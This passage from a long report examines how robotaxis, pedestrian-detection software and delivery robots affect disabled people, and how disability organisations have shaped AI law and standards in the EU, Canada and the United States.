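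Wilk and Williams both thought that accessible public transport mattered more than driverless taxis, although Williams accepted that some people would still need a car for the first or last part of a journey. On 3 December the London Assembly asked the Mayor and TfL to study how public transport could use driverless technology, according to its *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026). Some passengers would still need help boarding driverless buses, but disabled people can already lobby the public body responsible for London's bus network.

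Britain's law provides more safeguards for disabled people than the American bills and permits do. British officials must consider disabled passengers in every permit decision, a duty that has no equivalent in the House's SELF DRIVE Act. Companies with British permits will have to publish reports on how they serve disabled people, while much of the data in California stays confidential. TfL can also block a service, whereas San Diego's transport agency could only protest. But neither country has set a date for wheelchair-accessible robotaxis, and passengers on London's new service cannot yet ride alone, although blind Americans already do so in several cities.

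## Disabled pedestrians, vehicle detection and delivery robots, 2017–2026

Anyone who crosses a road may depend on a robotaxi's software to detect them, whether or not they choose to ride in one. Disabled pedestrians have particular reason to worry, because engineers train this software mostly on images of people who walk upright without a wheelchair, frame or stick. Disability campaigners have asked for rules on the problem since 2022, and a 2026 bill in Congress would require new cars to brake for wheelchair users. The evidence that driverless cars miss disabled people is weaker than campaigners sometimes suggest, because published tests use research software and the best-known example is an anecdote.

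A study of crashes between drivers and wheelchair users, reported by Medical Xpress (2015), found no evidence in three-quarters of cases that the driver had tried to avoid the collision. Many of the crashes happened where there was no crossing or traffic signal. The researcher, Kraemer, suggested that wheelchair users may be harder for drivers to notice because of their height, speed and position. Software that detected wheelchair users more reliably than human drivers do could therefore make streets safer.

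### How software detects people and predicts their movement

An object detector learns from images in which people have drawn a box round each object and labelled it, for example as "pedestrian" or "bicycle". During training, the software adjusts its internal settings so that its boxes and labels match the human ones. On a new image it produces boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and discards those that score too low.

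Rare body shapes and movements cause errors because they have little effect on training. If one in 1,000 people in a set of images uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses every wheelchair user but finds everyone else will still find 99.9 per cent of people. Engineers who look only at the overall score will not notice the problem.

Failing to detect a person is the most dangerous error. Mislabelling a person who has been detected often does no harm, since a car should stop for a pedestrian with or without a walking stick, but the car's software may also use the label to predict where the person will go. If it labels someone in a power wheelchair as a walking pedestrian, it might predict a speed of 1.4 metres a second when the chair is moving at 2.5. After two seconds the person would be more than two metres beyond the predicted position.

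### The wheelchair that moved backwards

Even a correct label can lead to a bad prediction. Campaigners usually cite an example from Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto. She has told several versions of it, which do not entirely agree.

In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) described a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He goes faster than most people walk, and his path can look erratic. Strangers sometimes assume he has lost control, grab the chair and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus thought machines were unlikely to understand him any better, but she did not mention testing any.

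*Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which Treviranus co-wrote, also mentions a friend who moves backwards. It attributes the example to an unnamed participant in an October 2018 workshop and again describes no test.

A version of an account that Treviranus published on a blog in 2018 reached American campaigners through *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*. Ian Moura, a doctoral student in social policy, wrote this brief for the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF) in November 2022. According to Moura, a researcher tested a model with images of a friend who moved backwards in her wheelchair. The model failed to recognise her as a person and indicated that the vehicle should drive on, in which case it would have hit her. Moura called this "anecdotal evidence".

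Treviranus gave more detail in a podcast interview, This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026). She said that in 2013 "our Ministry of Transportation" had asked her to test several systems that would decide whether an automated vehicle should stop, turn or proceed at an intersection. When she used a recording of her friend, all of them chose to proceed. The developers told her not to worry and added more data about wheelchair users at intersections. When she repeated the test, the systems made the same decision with greater confidence, because they had learned from the new data that people in wheelchairs move forwards.

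In the podcast, the systems misjudged which way the wheelchair would go, whereas in Moura's version the system did not recognise a person at all. Treviranus said that others had sometimes retold the story inaccurately, but she did not say which retellings she meant. Oddly, she predicted in her 2017 article that machines would misunderstand her friend, without mentioning that several had already done so in 2013. She may have left out the test because the article was only two pages long, and she may have changed details about her friend for privacy. None of these accounts names the systems or gives the recording or the results, so nobody can check or repeat the test.

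The mechanism she describes is plausible. A wheelchair user at the kerb might face away from the road and push off backwards at 1.5 metres a second. Software that predicts only forward movement for wheelchairs would place the person three metres farther from the road after two seconds, when they would actually be three metres into it, and the car would have had no reason to brake. Most prediction software also uses a person's recent positions, which would soon show the true direction, so the danger is greatest when the car has only just detected the person or has lost track of their earlier movement.

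More data can make such an error worse. If 49 of the 50 wheelchair users in a dataset move forwards, the software might predict forward movement with 98 per cent confidence. If engineers add 950 more people who all move forwards, the figure rises to 99.9 per cent. The added data are accurate, but they increase the software's confidence in the wrong prediction for the one person who does not move forwards. Treviranus concludes that adding data cannot solve the problem, because disabled people differ so much that they form no single group for software to learn. It seems safer to conclude more narrowly that images of typical wheelchair users can help a car detect a wheelchair, but that engineers should also test unusual movements, and that a car should slow down when it cannot reliably predict where somebody is going.

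Campaigners and journalists have often repeated the story with fewer qualifications. DREDF's 2023 briefing for Congress, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Accessibility for People with Disabilities*, referred to the unnamed model as "the AV's system". Nonprofit Quarterly introduced its discussion of Moura's brief with the general statement that self-driving cars "do not always see disabled people as people". In 2025 Tyson, of DREDF, spoke of "modeling and anecdotes" in which AVs sped up when they encountered a wheelchair user. Moura and Treviranus describe systems that decided to proceed, but neither mentions a vehicle speeding up. Tyson may have had other cases in mind.

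### What researchers have measured

The most detailed recent measurements come from *PMMA*, by Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) of Polytechnique Montréal. They filmed people with wheelchairs, walking frames and canes in a car park and labelled more than 28,000 images. They trained seven detectors on part of the set and tested them on the rest. The table gives the best score any detector achieved for six of the nine categories.

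| Person in the image | Best average precision |
|---|---|
| Alone in a wheelchair | 72.2% |
| Resting with a walking frame | 53.9% |
| Walking with a walking frame | 52.2% |
| Pushing an empty wheelchair | 44.2% |
| Walking without an aid | 44.1% |
| Walking with a cane | 14.0% |

Average precision combines how many people in a category the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit, so the score of 14 per cent does not mean that a car would miss 86 per cent of cane users. The detectors often confused cane users with people who had no aid, probably because a cane is thin and hard to see. This confusion also helps to explain the low score for people without aids. The detectors scored higher on wheelchair users than on either group because a wheelchair is large and distinctive, although they sometimes confused wheelchair users with people using walking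 frames.

These results support a narrower worry than the claim that software does not detect disabled people. Once engineers train a detector on wheelchairs, it can recognise them fairly well. It is much worse at identifying people with canes, which would matter if a car were meant to give slower walkers more time. The study's categories do not separate blind people's white canes from ordinary walking sticks, so the results do not show how well a detector would recognise a blind pedestrian.

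Liu and colleagues also tested how well software could follow each person from one image to the next. In one test clip, the most accurate combination of detector and tracker split 35 real tracks into 451. In another, it produced 34 tracks where there were 17. Each time the software starts a new track, it may lose the record of where the person was a moment earlier, which is the best evidence of the direction of travel for somebody moving backwards.

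Several features of the study limit how far its findings apply to real streets. All the images come from about 35 minutes of video, shot on one day with three wheelchairs, two walking frames and two canes. The camera was on a pole four metres high, well above the usual view from a car. The people in the images were graduate students who did not normally use mobility aids, so they may not have reproduced movements that come from disability or long practice. For *Wheelchair pedestrians assert participation and normality but compensate more for mobility barriers*, Boess, Hiemstra-van Mastrigt and colleagues (2026) interviewed wheelchair users in the Netherlands and went out with them. They found that wheelchair users did more to compensate for barriers to mobility, which students borrowing a wheelchair may not know how to do.

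Other datasets have different gaps. The Mobility Aid dataset has 17,079 images, but researchers collected them indoors, in places such as hospitals, according to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025). *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the test images contain 1,993 wheelchair users, 1,883 people with crutches, 2,174 people with walking frames and 6,208 pedestrians without aids. Disabled people are far more common in these images than on most streets. This gives a detector more examples to learn from, but it does not reproduce ordinary driving, where wheelchair users appear rarely and unexpectedly.

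The large public datasets filmed from cars mostly put all pedestrians in one category, so researchers cannot use them to compare disabled pedestrians with others. nuScenes has a wheelchair label, although Liu and colleagues include it among these datasets. Its standard detection test ignores that label, so a detector can get a high score without finding any wheelchair users.

Labels can be unreliable even where they exist. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) describes a dataset for which the first author judged from appearance who was 50 or older. Judging disability from a photograph is at least as hard, because many disabilities are invisible. Moura had warned about labels based on guesswork.

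Miss rates, the share of people a detector fails to find, would measure danger more directly. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared the miss rates of several research detectors, all trained on street images, across body positions. The detectors missed people more often when their legs were together than when they were in mid-stride, and more often from the side than from the front or back. Hiding any joint, for example behind a parked car, also raised the miss rate. The study did not test disabled people, but its results suggest that these detectors rely partly on the shape of a walking body. It is reasonable to expect more misses for people who sit, or who stand still for long periods, but somebody would have to measure this.

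None of these studies tested a robotaxi. Robotaxis generally combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so they can detect a solid object in the road without identifying it. Their developers also have far more driving data than a university. One of the Montreal detectors is about ten years old. The studies show what can go wrong and which groups to test, but not how often a Waymo car misses wheelchair users. They also don't settle Treviranus's claim about added data, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the detectors' scores before and after training on mobility aids.

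### From the Moura brief to the Magnus White bill

Moura's brief recommended that datasets include people with many kinds of disability and of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds. It also recommended that companies explain how they compiled their data, and that outside experts and disabled people audit both the data and the software. The brief called for companies to test situations that put disabled people at particular risk, such as when a missing kerb ramp or uncleared snow forces a wheelchair user into the road.

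Moura also saw dangers in collecting the data. Disabled people already face more surveillance than others, and they may be identifiable even in anonymous records. Computer-generated images would avoid some of these dangers, but Moura did not want companies to use them instead of better data about real people. It is hard to collect such data and protect privacy, because the unusual movements that make a person's data useful for testing also make that person easy to identify.

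DREDF took the demand for audits and dataset standards to its 2023 congressional briefing. In 2024, according to Tyson, it raised the detection of disabled pedestrians on a US Department of Transportation advisory committee. Disability organisations sent Congress a draft bill in December 2025 that would require automated driving systems to detect and respond to disabled pedestrians. According to the summary in the American Council of the Blind's *Draft Disability Access in AVs and Motor Vehicles Bill*, regulators would have up to eight years to issue that rule, three years for a rule on ramps and four for one on automated restraints. The organisations may have allowed more time for detection because engineers already have designs for ramps and restraints, whereas a detection rule would need a new kind of test.

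A bill with a different origin has moved faster. Magnus White, a 17-year-old racing cyclist, died in 2023 when a distracted driver hit him in Boulder, Colorado. His parents set up the White Line Foundation, which championed the bill named after him, according to Cycling Weekly's *New bill honours memory of American teen cyclist Magnus White*. The bill concerns automatic emergency braking, which uses sensors to detect a likely collision and applies the brakes. Streetsblog USA (2025) reported that an earlier version, introduced in December 2024, already covered people in wheelchairs.

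A 2024 federal rule requires new light vehicles in the United States to brake automatically for pedestrians. Its track tests use mannequins of an adult and a child on foot, none with a wheelchair, walking frame or cane. There is no separate federal test of how driverless software responds to pedestrians, so no binding federal test checks whether a car will brake for a visibly disabled person.

The *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would make the Department of Transportation amend the 2024 rule to require braking systems to detect and respond to "vulnerable road users", including "individuals traveling in wheelchairs", in daylight and low light. The department would have 180 days to start work on the new rule and two years to finish it, and carmakers would have up to two more years to comply. If the bill became law in January 2027, all new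 cars would have to comply by the middle of 2031.

The bill does not name people with canes or walking frames, though they count as pedestrians. It requires systems to work for all colours of skin, clothing and protective gear, but has no similar requirement for posture, mobility aids or unusual movement. The department could therefore test one typical wheelchair moving forwards and consider that enough. A car could pass this test and still fail to predict the movements of Treviranus's friend. To prevent that, disability organisations would have to help write the test procedure.

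Moura's brief probably did not lead to the wheelchair clause. The bill contains none of Moura's proposals on datasets or audits, and its public supporters come mainly from cycling. The office of its sponsor, Congresswoman Yvette Clarke, published an endorsement from the cycling group PeopleForBikes. Disability campaigners may have influenced the wording in private, but the cyclists' campaign is the better documented explanation.

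The House subcommittee forwarded the Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026 by voice vote on 10 February 2026, according to wtfvote.us (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act would also require driverless cars to detect wheelchair users, but manufacturers would provide the evidence in their own safety cases. The Magnus White bill would lead to a common standard for all new light vehicles, including those that people drive.

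### Delivery robots on the pavement

Delivery robots extend the problem to pavements, where disabled people have a stronger claim to be safe from vehicles than on roads. Virginia passed the first state law on the robots in February 2017. Starship Technologies, which makes them, helped the sponsors draft it. The law allowed robots weighing up to 50 pounds, excluding their load, to use pavements and crossings at up to 10 mph. Idaho and Wisconsin passed similar laws that year.

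Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, uses a power wheelchair. In October 2019 she was crossing a busy road, but a Starship robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to reach the pavement. The Canadian magazine Policy Options quotes her written account: "I found myself sitting in the street." After she described the incident publicly, the university paused the robot trial.

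The robot did not hit Ackerman, and it may have detected her. Stopping when a person approaches is sensible around most pedestrians, who can walk round the robot and step over the kerb. But stopping on a ramp is dangerous, because a wheelchair user may have no other way out of the road. To prevent this, the robot would need an instruction to keep ramps clear, not just better detection. A wheelchair user would probably have suggested that instruction at the design stage. A legal duty to give way to pedestrians might not help either, if the company could argue that a stationary robot had given way.

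Pennsylvania legalised delivery robots in 2020, a year after the incident, with much higher limits than Virginia's original law. It allowed robots of up to 550 pounds on pavements at up to 12 mph, about four times walking speed. Toronto's council, by contrast, voted in December 2021 to ban the robots from pavements, partly because of the danger to disabled and older people.

Ackerman's experience is a single case, but some evidence suggests that conflicts with pedestrians are common. According to Policy Options, researchers watched robots on the Northern Arizona University campus for five days in 2021 and recorded 40 dangerous near-misses with pedestrians and another 60 encounters of moderate risk. They judged the robots to be at fault in most cases. The magazine's summary does not include the number of disabled pedestrians or the number of encounters that passed without trouble, so the figures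 cannot be used to calculate the risk to wheelchair users. Policy Options notes that most research on the robots has dealt with engineering problems and persuading consumers to accept them.

Deitz (2023) writes in *Outlier bias* that delivery robots and AVs have both failed to "see" or comprehend wheelchair riders and people with service animals, although their makers promise disabled people more freedom. Some disabled people benefit from having food or medicine delivered, but the people who share the pavement with the robot, unlike the customer, have not chosen the service. At a panel discussion reported by UTTRI, the University of Toronto's transport research institute, Professor Shauna Brail asked which vehicles have a right to use the pavement and who owns the images that the robots' cameras collect. Moura's worry about surveillance also applies here, since a robot's footage of a disabled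 pedestrian may end up in its maker's training data without that person's consent.

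## Disability organisations in AI law and AI standards, 2019–2026

Disability organisations have tried to influence general rules on artificial intelligence as well as rules on vehicles. In the European Union they lobbied for a binding law and won an accessibility duty that is narrower than they wanted and starts in December 2027. In Canada disabled people helped write a much more demanding standard, but it is voluntary. In the United States the government invited comments on a national AI plan, then published one with no recommendation on disability access.

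| | European Union | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | EU institutions decided, and disability groups lobbied them | A committee of 17, under a rule that at least 30% of members be disabled | White House officials decided, and anyone could comment |
| Main requests | Accessibility for every AI system | Accessible systems, fair results and a human alternative | Open-source tools, privacy and tests for disability bias |
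| Final text | Accessibility for "high-risk" systems only | All three requests | Support for open-source AI, but nothing on disability access |
| Who can enforce it | National authorities, from December 2027 | Nobody | Nobody, though older laws such as the ADA still apply |

### The European Disability Forum and the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and set extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a university place or social benefits. It mentioned accessibility for disabled people only as something that makers of lower-risk systems might promise in voluntary codes of conduct.

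Disabled people and their families run the European Disability Forum (EDF), a federation of disabled people's organisations from across Europe. Its *Position Paper on the European Commission Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) called for accessibility requirements for every AI system and its instructions, whatever the system's risk level. One of its examples was a self-driving car, where a disabled passenger who cannot use the controls for overseeing the car could be in great danger.

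EDF wanted outside assessors to check high-risk systems, including for accessibility, because the draft mostly let companies check their own. It also asked for complaint procedures that disabled people could use and public money for AI projects led by their organisations. Citing article 4(3) of the UN disability convention, it asked governments to involve these organisations in making and monitoring AI policy.

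EDF's most ambitious demand was to ban many of the uses that the draft classed as high-risk, including AI that decides access to jobs, education and benefits. EDF argued that job applicants often do not know that an algorithm has assessed them, which makes discrimination very hard to challenge. A ban would also have ruled out any tool that treated disabled applicants more fairly than human recruiters do. EDF did allow for beneficial uses of emotion recognition, proposing to ban companies and public authorities from using it but to let individuals use it as assistive technology.

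In April 2022, the European Disability Forum (EDF) and several digital rights groups, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, repeated the main demand in a joint paper, *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI*. The European Parliament's negotiating position did not go that far. In *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a statement on Parliament's vote on the position, EDF warned that systems in the lower risk classes could become high-risk for disabled people if nobody considered accessibility.

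The final EU AI Act of 2024 treats AI for hiring, education and benefits as high-risk but does not ban it. Article 16 requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the systems meet the accessibility requirements of two EU directives. The Web Accessibility Directive covers public bodies' websites and apps, and the European Accessibility Act covers certain consumer products and services.

The European Disability Forum (EDF) called the deal on the EU's AI Act a "partial win" in its *AI Act agreement*. EDF's president, Yannis Vardakastanis, said the Act addressed human rights "but not as comprehensively as we hoped for". The European Union of the Deaf (EUD) thought the rules on accountability and transparency were too weak to protect disabled people fully.

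EDF can reasonably claim some of the credit for the accessibility duty. The Commission's draft had no such duty. In 2021 EDF asked for one that matched the wording of existing accessibility law, "notably" the European Accessibility Act, and the final clause refers to that Act by number. Other groups asked for the same thing.

### How far the accessibility duty reaches

In *EU AI Act*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reads the duty narrowly, as applying where a high-risk system already falls under EU accessibility law. Self-service terminals, transport booking and consumer banking may fall under that law. On this reading, a high-risk tool that ranks job applicants would probably not be covered if only a factory's own recruiters used it, although a blind recruiter might be unable to operate it. EDF had specifically wanted AI systems to be accessible to disabled people who work with them.

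The EU AI Act's introductory text gives some support to a wider reading. It says that providers should ensure, by design, "full compliance with accessibility requirements, including" the two directives. That could mean that every high-risk system has to meet the directives' standards, even if the directives would not otherwise cover it. The courts may have to settle this once the duty applies.

Neither reading helps with EDF's example of the self-driving car. The Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle safety laws and applies only a few of its own articles to them. Article 16 is not one of those, so it does not require a robotaxi company to make the AI that drives its cars accessible. European disability organisations would have to seek that duty in vehicle law, as American ones have been doing in Congress.

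The Act also bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to disability, age or social or economic situation, if it distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply to a sales chatbot that targets people with intellectual disabilities and pushes them into ruinous contracts. It would not apply to a hiring tool that merely gives disabled applicants low scores, because the tool does not change their behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the European Commission has promised guidelines on it as part of its disability strategy. The Commission's first draft of the Act already contained a version of the ban, so it did not result from EDF's campaign.

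### The 2026 changes to the Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, to simplify the Act. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 June, according to *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position* by EPR, a network of disability service providers.

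The accessibility duty for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or benefits decisions, was due to start in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) objects that, until then, these systems can keep shaping decisions about jobs, benefits and education without the Act's full protection.

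The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. Without a standard, companies have to work out for themselves what requirements such as adequate risk management mean. This is a weaker reason for delaying the accessibility duty, because Europe already has a detailed accessibility standard for digital products, EN 301 549. It covers software, websites and documents, and since 2018 public bodies have been able to show compliance with the web directive by following it.

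How much disabled people lose from the delay depends on which reading of the duty is right. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025, so companies must make the products and services it covers accessible regardless of the AI Act. If Hogan Lovells is right, the AI Act mostly adds another authority that can check compliance. On the wider reading, the delay leaves systems such as the factory's recruitment tool without any accessibility requirement for another 16 months.

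EDF also objects to a change in how national equality bodies, which help people who have suffered discrimination, get evidence. These bodies were to have the right to demand documents about high-risk systems directly from companies, but they must now ask a market surveillance authority to obtain them. That authority must act without undue delay, but its staff mainly know about product safety, and EDF fears that they will be slow or will filter requests. The equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws.

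The most difficult dispute is about data on disability. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, including health data, to find and correct bias. The new law extends this permission to providers and users of AI systems at every risk level. They do not need consent, but the data must be strictly necessary and they may not reuse it for other purposes. Lawmakers argue that a biased tool can do harm whatever its risk class. A company that does not know which applicants are disabled cannot easily find out whether its software rejects them more often.

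EDF agrees that companies must look for bias. But it objects that a company would largely decide for itself when it needs the data and how much to take, and that the people concerned could not refuse. The data may include a deaf person's face and signing style or the voice of someone with unusual speech, which are valuable to developers. "Without strict limits, this risks turning inclusion into extraction," EDF wrote. It wants people to control such data and be paid fairly for it. The new law contains limits, but much will depend on whether anyone checks that companies follow them.

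### Who can afford to write Europe's AI standards

Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is writing the delayed standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management, data quality and human oversight among the committee's subjects. Because following the finished standards will count as evidence of compliance, the committee's choices could determine, for instance, whether a company has to test a hiring tool on disabled applicants.

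Most of the committee's members represent business. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the 143 members. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent, while civil society had 9 per cent. Microsoft and IBM had four members each. A headcount does not show who won which argument, and companies know most about how the systems work, but civil society had only about 13 members to represent consumers, workers, disabled people and every other public interest.

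Anyone can apply to take part, but the work takes a lot of time. Large companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years. Most of the experts who contributed to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to civil society participation, including the time commitment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, citing a lack of resources or awareness.

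Cost is also a problem for organisations far bigger than most disability groups. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents unions across Europe, complained in slides (ETUC, 2026) that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. National standards bodies cast the votes, so organisations have to persuade them country by country, and ETUC does not have an expert for each of the 34 national members. ETUC described its formal right to give an opinion on drafts as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

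The European Disability Forum (EDF) describes similar obstacles in its advice to members on standards. National standards bodies often charge fees to join their committees, and disabled people can face accessibility barriers when they try to take part. EDF is already following six accessibility standards written by other committees, including the revision of EN 301 549. JTC 21's work on data and oversight adds to the load on the same small organisations. EDF responds by cooperating with the consumers' body ANEC and backing technical experts who can argue its positions.

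ANEC, ETUC, a small-business association and several non-profit groups attended the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). About 200 people had registered. ANEC may well raise disability there, but it has to represent every kind of consumer.

The committee has a task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) describes the group's plans, which included indicators to measure participation, and webinars and workshops for people who do not know the standards system. The group meant to hold these events "at a more advanced stage" of the work, when many of the important choices may already have been made. In 2026 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) also agreed to contribute its research to the committee. That should bring in knowledge of discrimination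 law, but FRA is an official agency and does not answer to disabled people's organisations.

The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a 2026 letter from an inquiry into the AI standards, acknowledges the efforts to include more people but finds that important issues remain. Time pressure has made inclusion harder. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to finish sooner. Faster work favours people who attend full-time, but delays also disadvantage disabled people, because late standards were one reason for postponing the Act's protections.

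### Canada's standard for accessible and equitable AI

Canada's Parliament passed the Accessible Canada Act in 2019 to remove barriers to disabled people in areas under federal control. The Act gave a new federal body, Accessibility Standards Canada, the job of writing standards. Disabled people hold most of the seats on its board. The body published *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2) in December 2025.

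Jutta Treviranus, who tells the story of the wheelchair user who moves backwards, chaired the committee of 17. Her research centre wrote the draft the committee worked from, according to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*. The other members included academics, officials, and staff from Adobe and the education software company D2L. Two came from federations of disabled people's organisations, both European: Kave Noori, EDF's AI policy officer, and Mia Ahlgren of the Swedish Disability Rights Federation. No member came from a Canadian equivalent, although one member, Gary Birch, heads the Neil Squire Society, which provides technology and employment services to disabled Canadians.

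Accessibility Standards Canada requires at least 30 per cent of the experts on each committee to be disabled, which means at least six on a committee of this size. The actual share may be higher. The organisation's *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI* describes the committee as "primarily" disabled people and members of other disadvantaged groups, but gives no separate figure for disabled people.

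The committee worked by consensus, opened its draft to public review and then approved the final text. Accessibility Standards Canada pays disabled members and provides the adjustments they need to take part. It publishes its standards free of charge, with summaries in plain language and two sign languages. These arrangements address several of the barriers that EDF describes in Europe.

The requirements go well beyond the EU's. Suppose a Canadian bank wants to use AI to assess loan applications and decides to follow the standard. It would have to:

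- announce its plan publicly and notify national disability organisations
- pay disabled people or their organisations to test the system before using it
- make the system usable by disabled customers and staff, which includes meeting the relevant parts of EN 301 549
- report separately how well the system performs for disabled people
- let applicants choose a decision made without AI, or one that a person checks, with no extra cost or delay
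- keep a public register of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers
- stop using the system if it no longer meets the criteria for accessibility or fairness

Treviranus's influence is clear in the section on "statistical discrimination", the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average. The text follows her view that more data cannot solve this problem, because disabled people would probably remain outliers even with full proportional representation. It therefore forbids organisations to subject them to AI-assisted decisions without informed consent and an equivalent alternative. This protects people whose circumstances no dataset captures, but it is expensive, because a bank, for example, would have to keep enough trained staff to decide cases by hand.

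Many of the clauses would be hard to audit. AI systems must perform "comparably" for disabled people and others, but the clauses don't specify how close the results must be. If a speech recogniser gets 95 per cent of words right for most customers and 85 per cent for people with slurred speech, an auditor could argue that it complies or that it doesn't. The committee chose this approach because it believed technical precision could not capture the diversity of disabled people or keep up with AI. It expects more exact guidance to follow and leaves organisations to agree limits on unacceptable risk with national disability organisations.

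The standard also requires organisations to publish separate results for disabled people and to make it impossible to identify anyone from the data. These requirements are difficult to combine. For example, a bank with three deafblind customers could hardly report on them as a group without revealing something about each.

Accessibility Standards Canada's AI standard is voluntary, and no Canadian authority can legally enforce it, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*. Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend the standard to the minister responsible for the Accessible Canada Act, and a regulation could then make it compulsory for banks, airlines and other federally regulated organisations. A buyer can also write it into a contract. Without such a regulation or contract, a disabled customer cannot rely on the standard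 itself to demand a human decision.

### The American AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited the public to comment on a national AI Action Plan. A group of accessibility researchers replied with *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025).

The researchers wanted the government to support open-source AI, so that disabled people could adapt tools to their own needs and inspect the data behind them. They also asked for privacy protection, because software can infer a disability from ordinary activity such as mouse movements, perhaps before the person has a diagnosis. People who depend on technology to speak or to follow speech may have no other way to discuss private matters. The researchers therefore favoured AI that runs on a person's own device.

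The group's main example of bias came from an earlier experiment with ChatGPT. The experimenters gave it two versions of the same CV, one of which also listed a leadership award, a scholarship and a presentation connected with disability. ChatGPT usually ranked the version without these achievements higher. The group wanted standard tests so that developers could check for such bias before release. It supported regulation but expected this to be the least effective remedy, because AI changes much faster than legislation.

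America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, encourages open-source AI and better methods for testing AI systems. The researchers had asked for both, but so had many companies and universities, and the plan presents open models mainly as a benefit to business, research and American influence abroad. It makes no recommendation on disability access or bias against disabled people. Nothing in the text suggests that the accessibility arguments changed it.

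The plan also called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks, the main one in the United States. The guide is voluntary, and its 2023 edition has little about disability beyond a warning that a system can treat demographic groups roughly equally and still be inaccessible to disabled people. The plan does not clearly require NIST to delete that warning, but it makes a fuller treatment of disability less likely.

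The US Access Board lost some official backing at about the same time. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had encouraged the Board to consult disabled people and make recommendations about the technology. The Board keeps its older power to write accessibility standards for the technology that federal agencies buy and use, including software that uses AI. These standards bind the agencies, so they may be more useful to disability organisations than another general plan. But they deal mainly with whether disabled people can operate a product, so they would not stop an accessible hiring tool from ranking disabled applicants too low.

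### The case for committee seats

Canada provides the best argument for giving disabled people seats on standards committees. Its committee included paid testing, human alternatives and a public register of harms, none of which Article 16 requires. Committee members can help decide what a draft is about, while lobbyists usually have to react to someone else's draft, as EDF did in 2021. The Canadian text starts from people whom statistics describe badly, which a committee of software companies probably would not have done.

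Canada also shows that some of the barriers in Europe come from money and organisation. A standards body can pay disabled members, provide interpreters and publish documents that people can read. Doing the same in JTC 21 would help, but national bodies cast the votes, so paying a few disabled experts would not be enough. European disability organisations would need funds and people in many countries, or an ally with a vote.

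Technical language is harder to deal with, because some of it is unavoidable. EDF's use of sympathetic experts is a sensible response, although it makes the organisation dependent on people who may not be disabled. The Ada Lovelace Institute raises a deeper objection, that technical standards are unlikely to answer the legal and political questions in the Act. One such question is how much worse a hiring tool may perform for disabled applicants before it becomes unacceptable. A disability organisation that joins a committee to argue about this may find that engineers consider it outside their task, while politicians assume the engineers are handling it.

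Tokenism is a danger even where disabled people have many seats. A single disability representative among 143 members could give a standard the appearance of approval without changing it. Canada's 30 per cent rule makes that less likely, but the disabled people it counts, like the members of Britain's advisory panel, need not answer to any organisation. Treviranus and her centre had more opportunity to shape the text than any membership organisation did. This may have improved the text, since they have studied the subject for years.

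The Canadian text may also be strong partly because it is voluntary. Adobe and D2L had little to lose when their employees agreed to clauses that the companies could later ignore. If the minister proposed making the standard compulsory, banks and software firms would have much more reason to object to the cost of human alternatives. Resistance to the 1979 bus lift rule was likewise strongest once operators had to pay for lifts.

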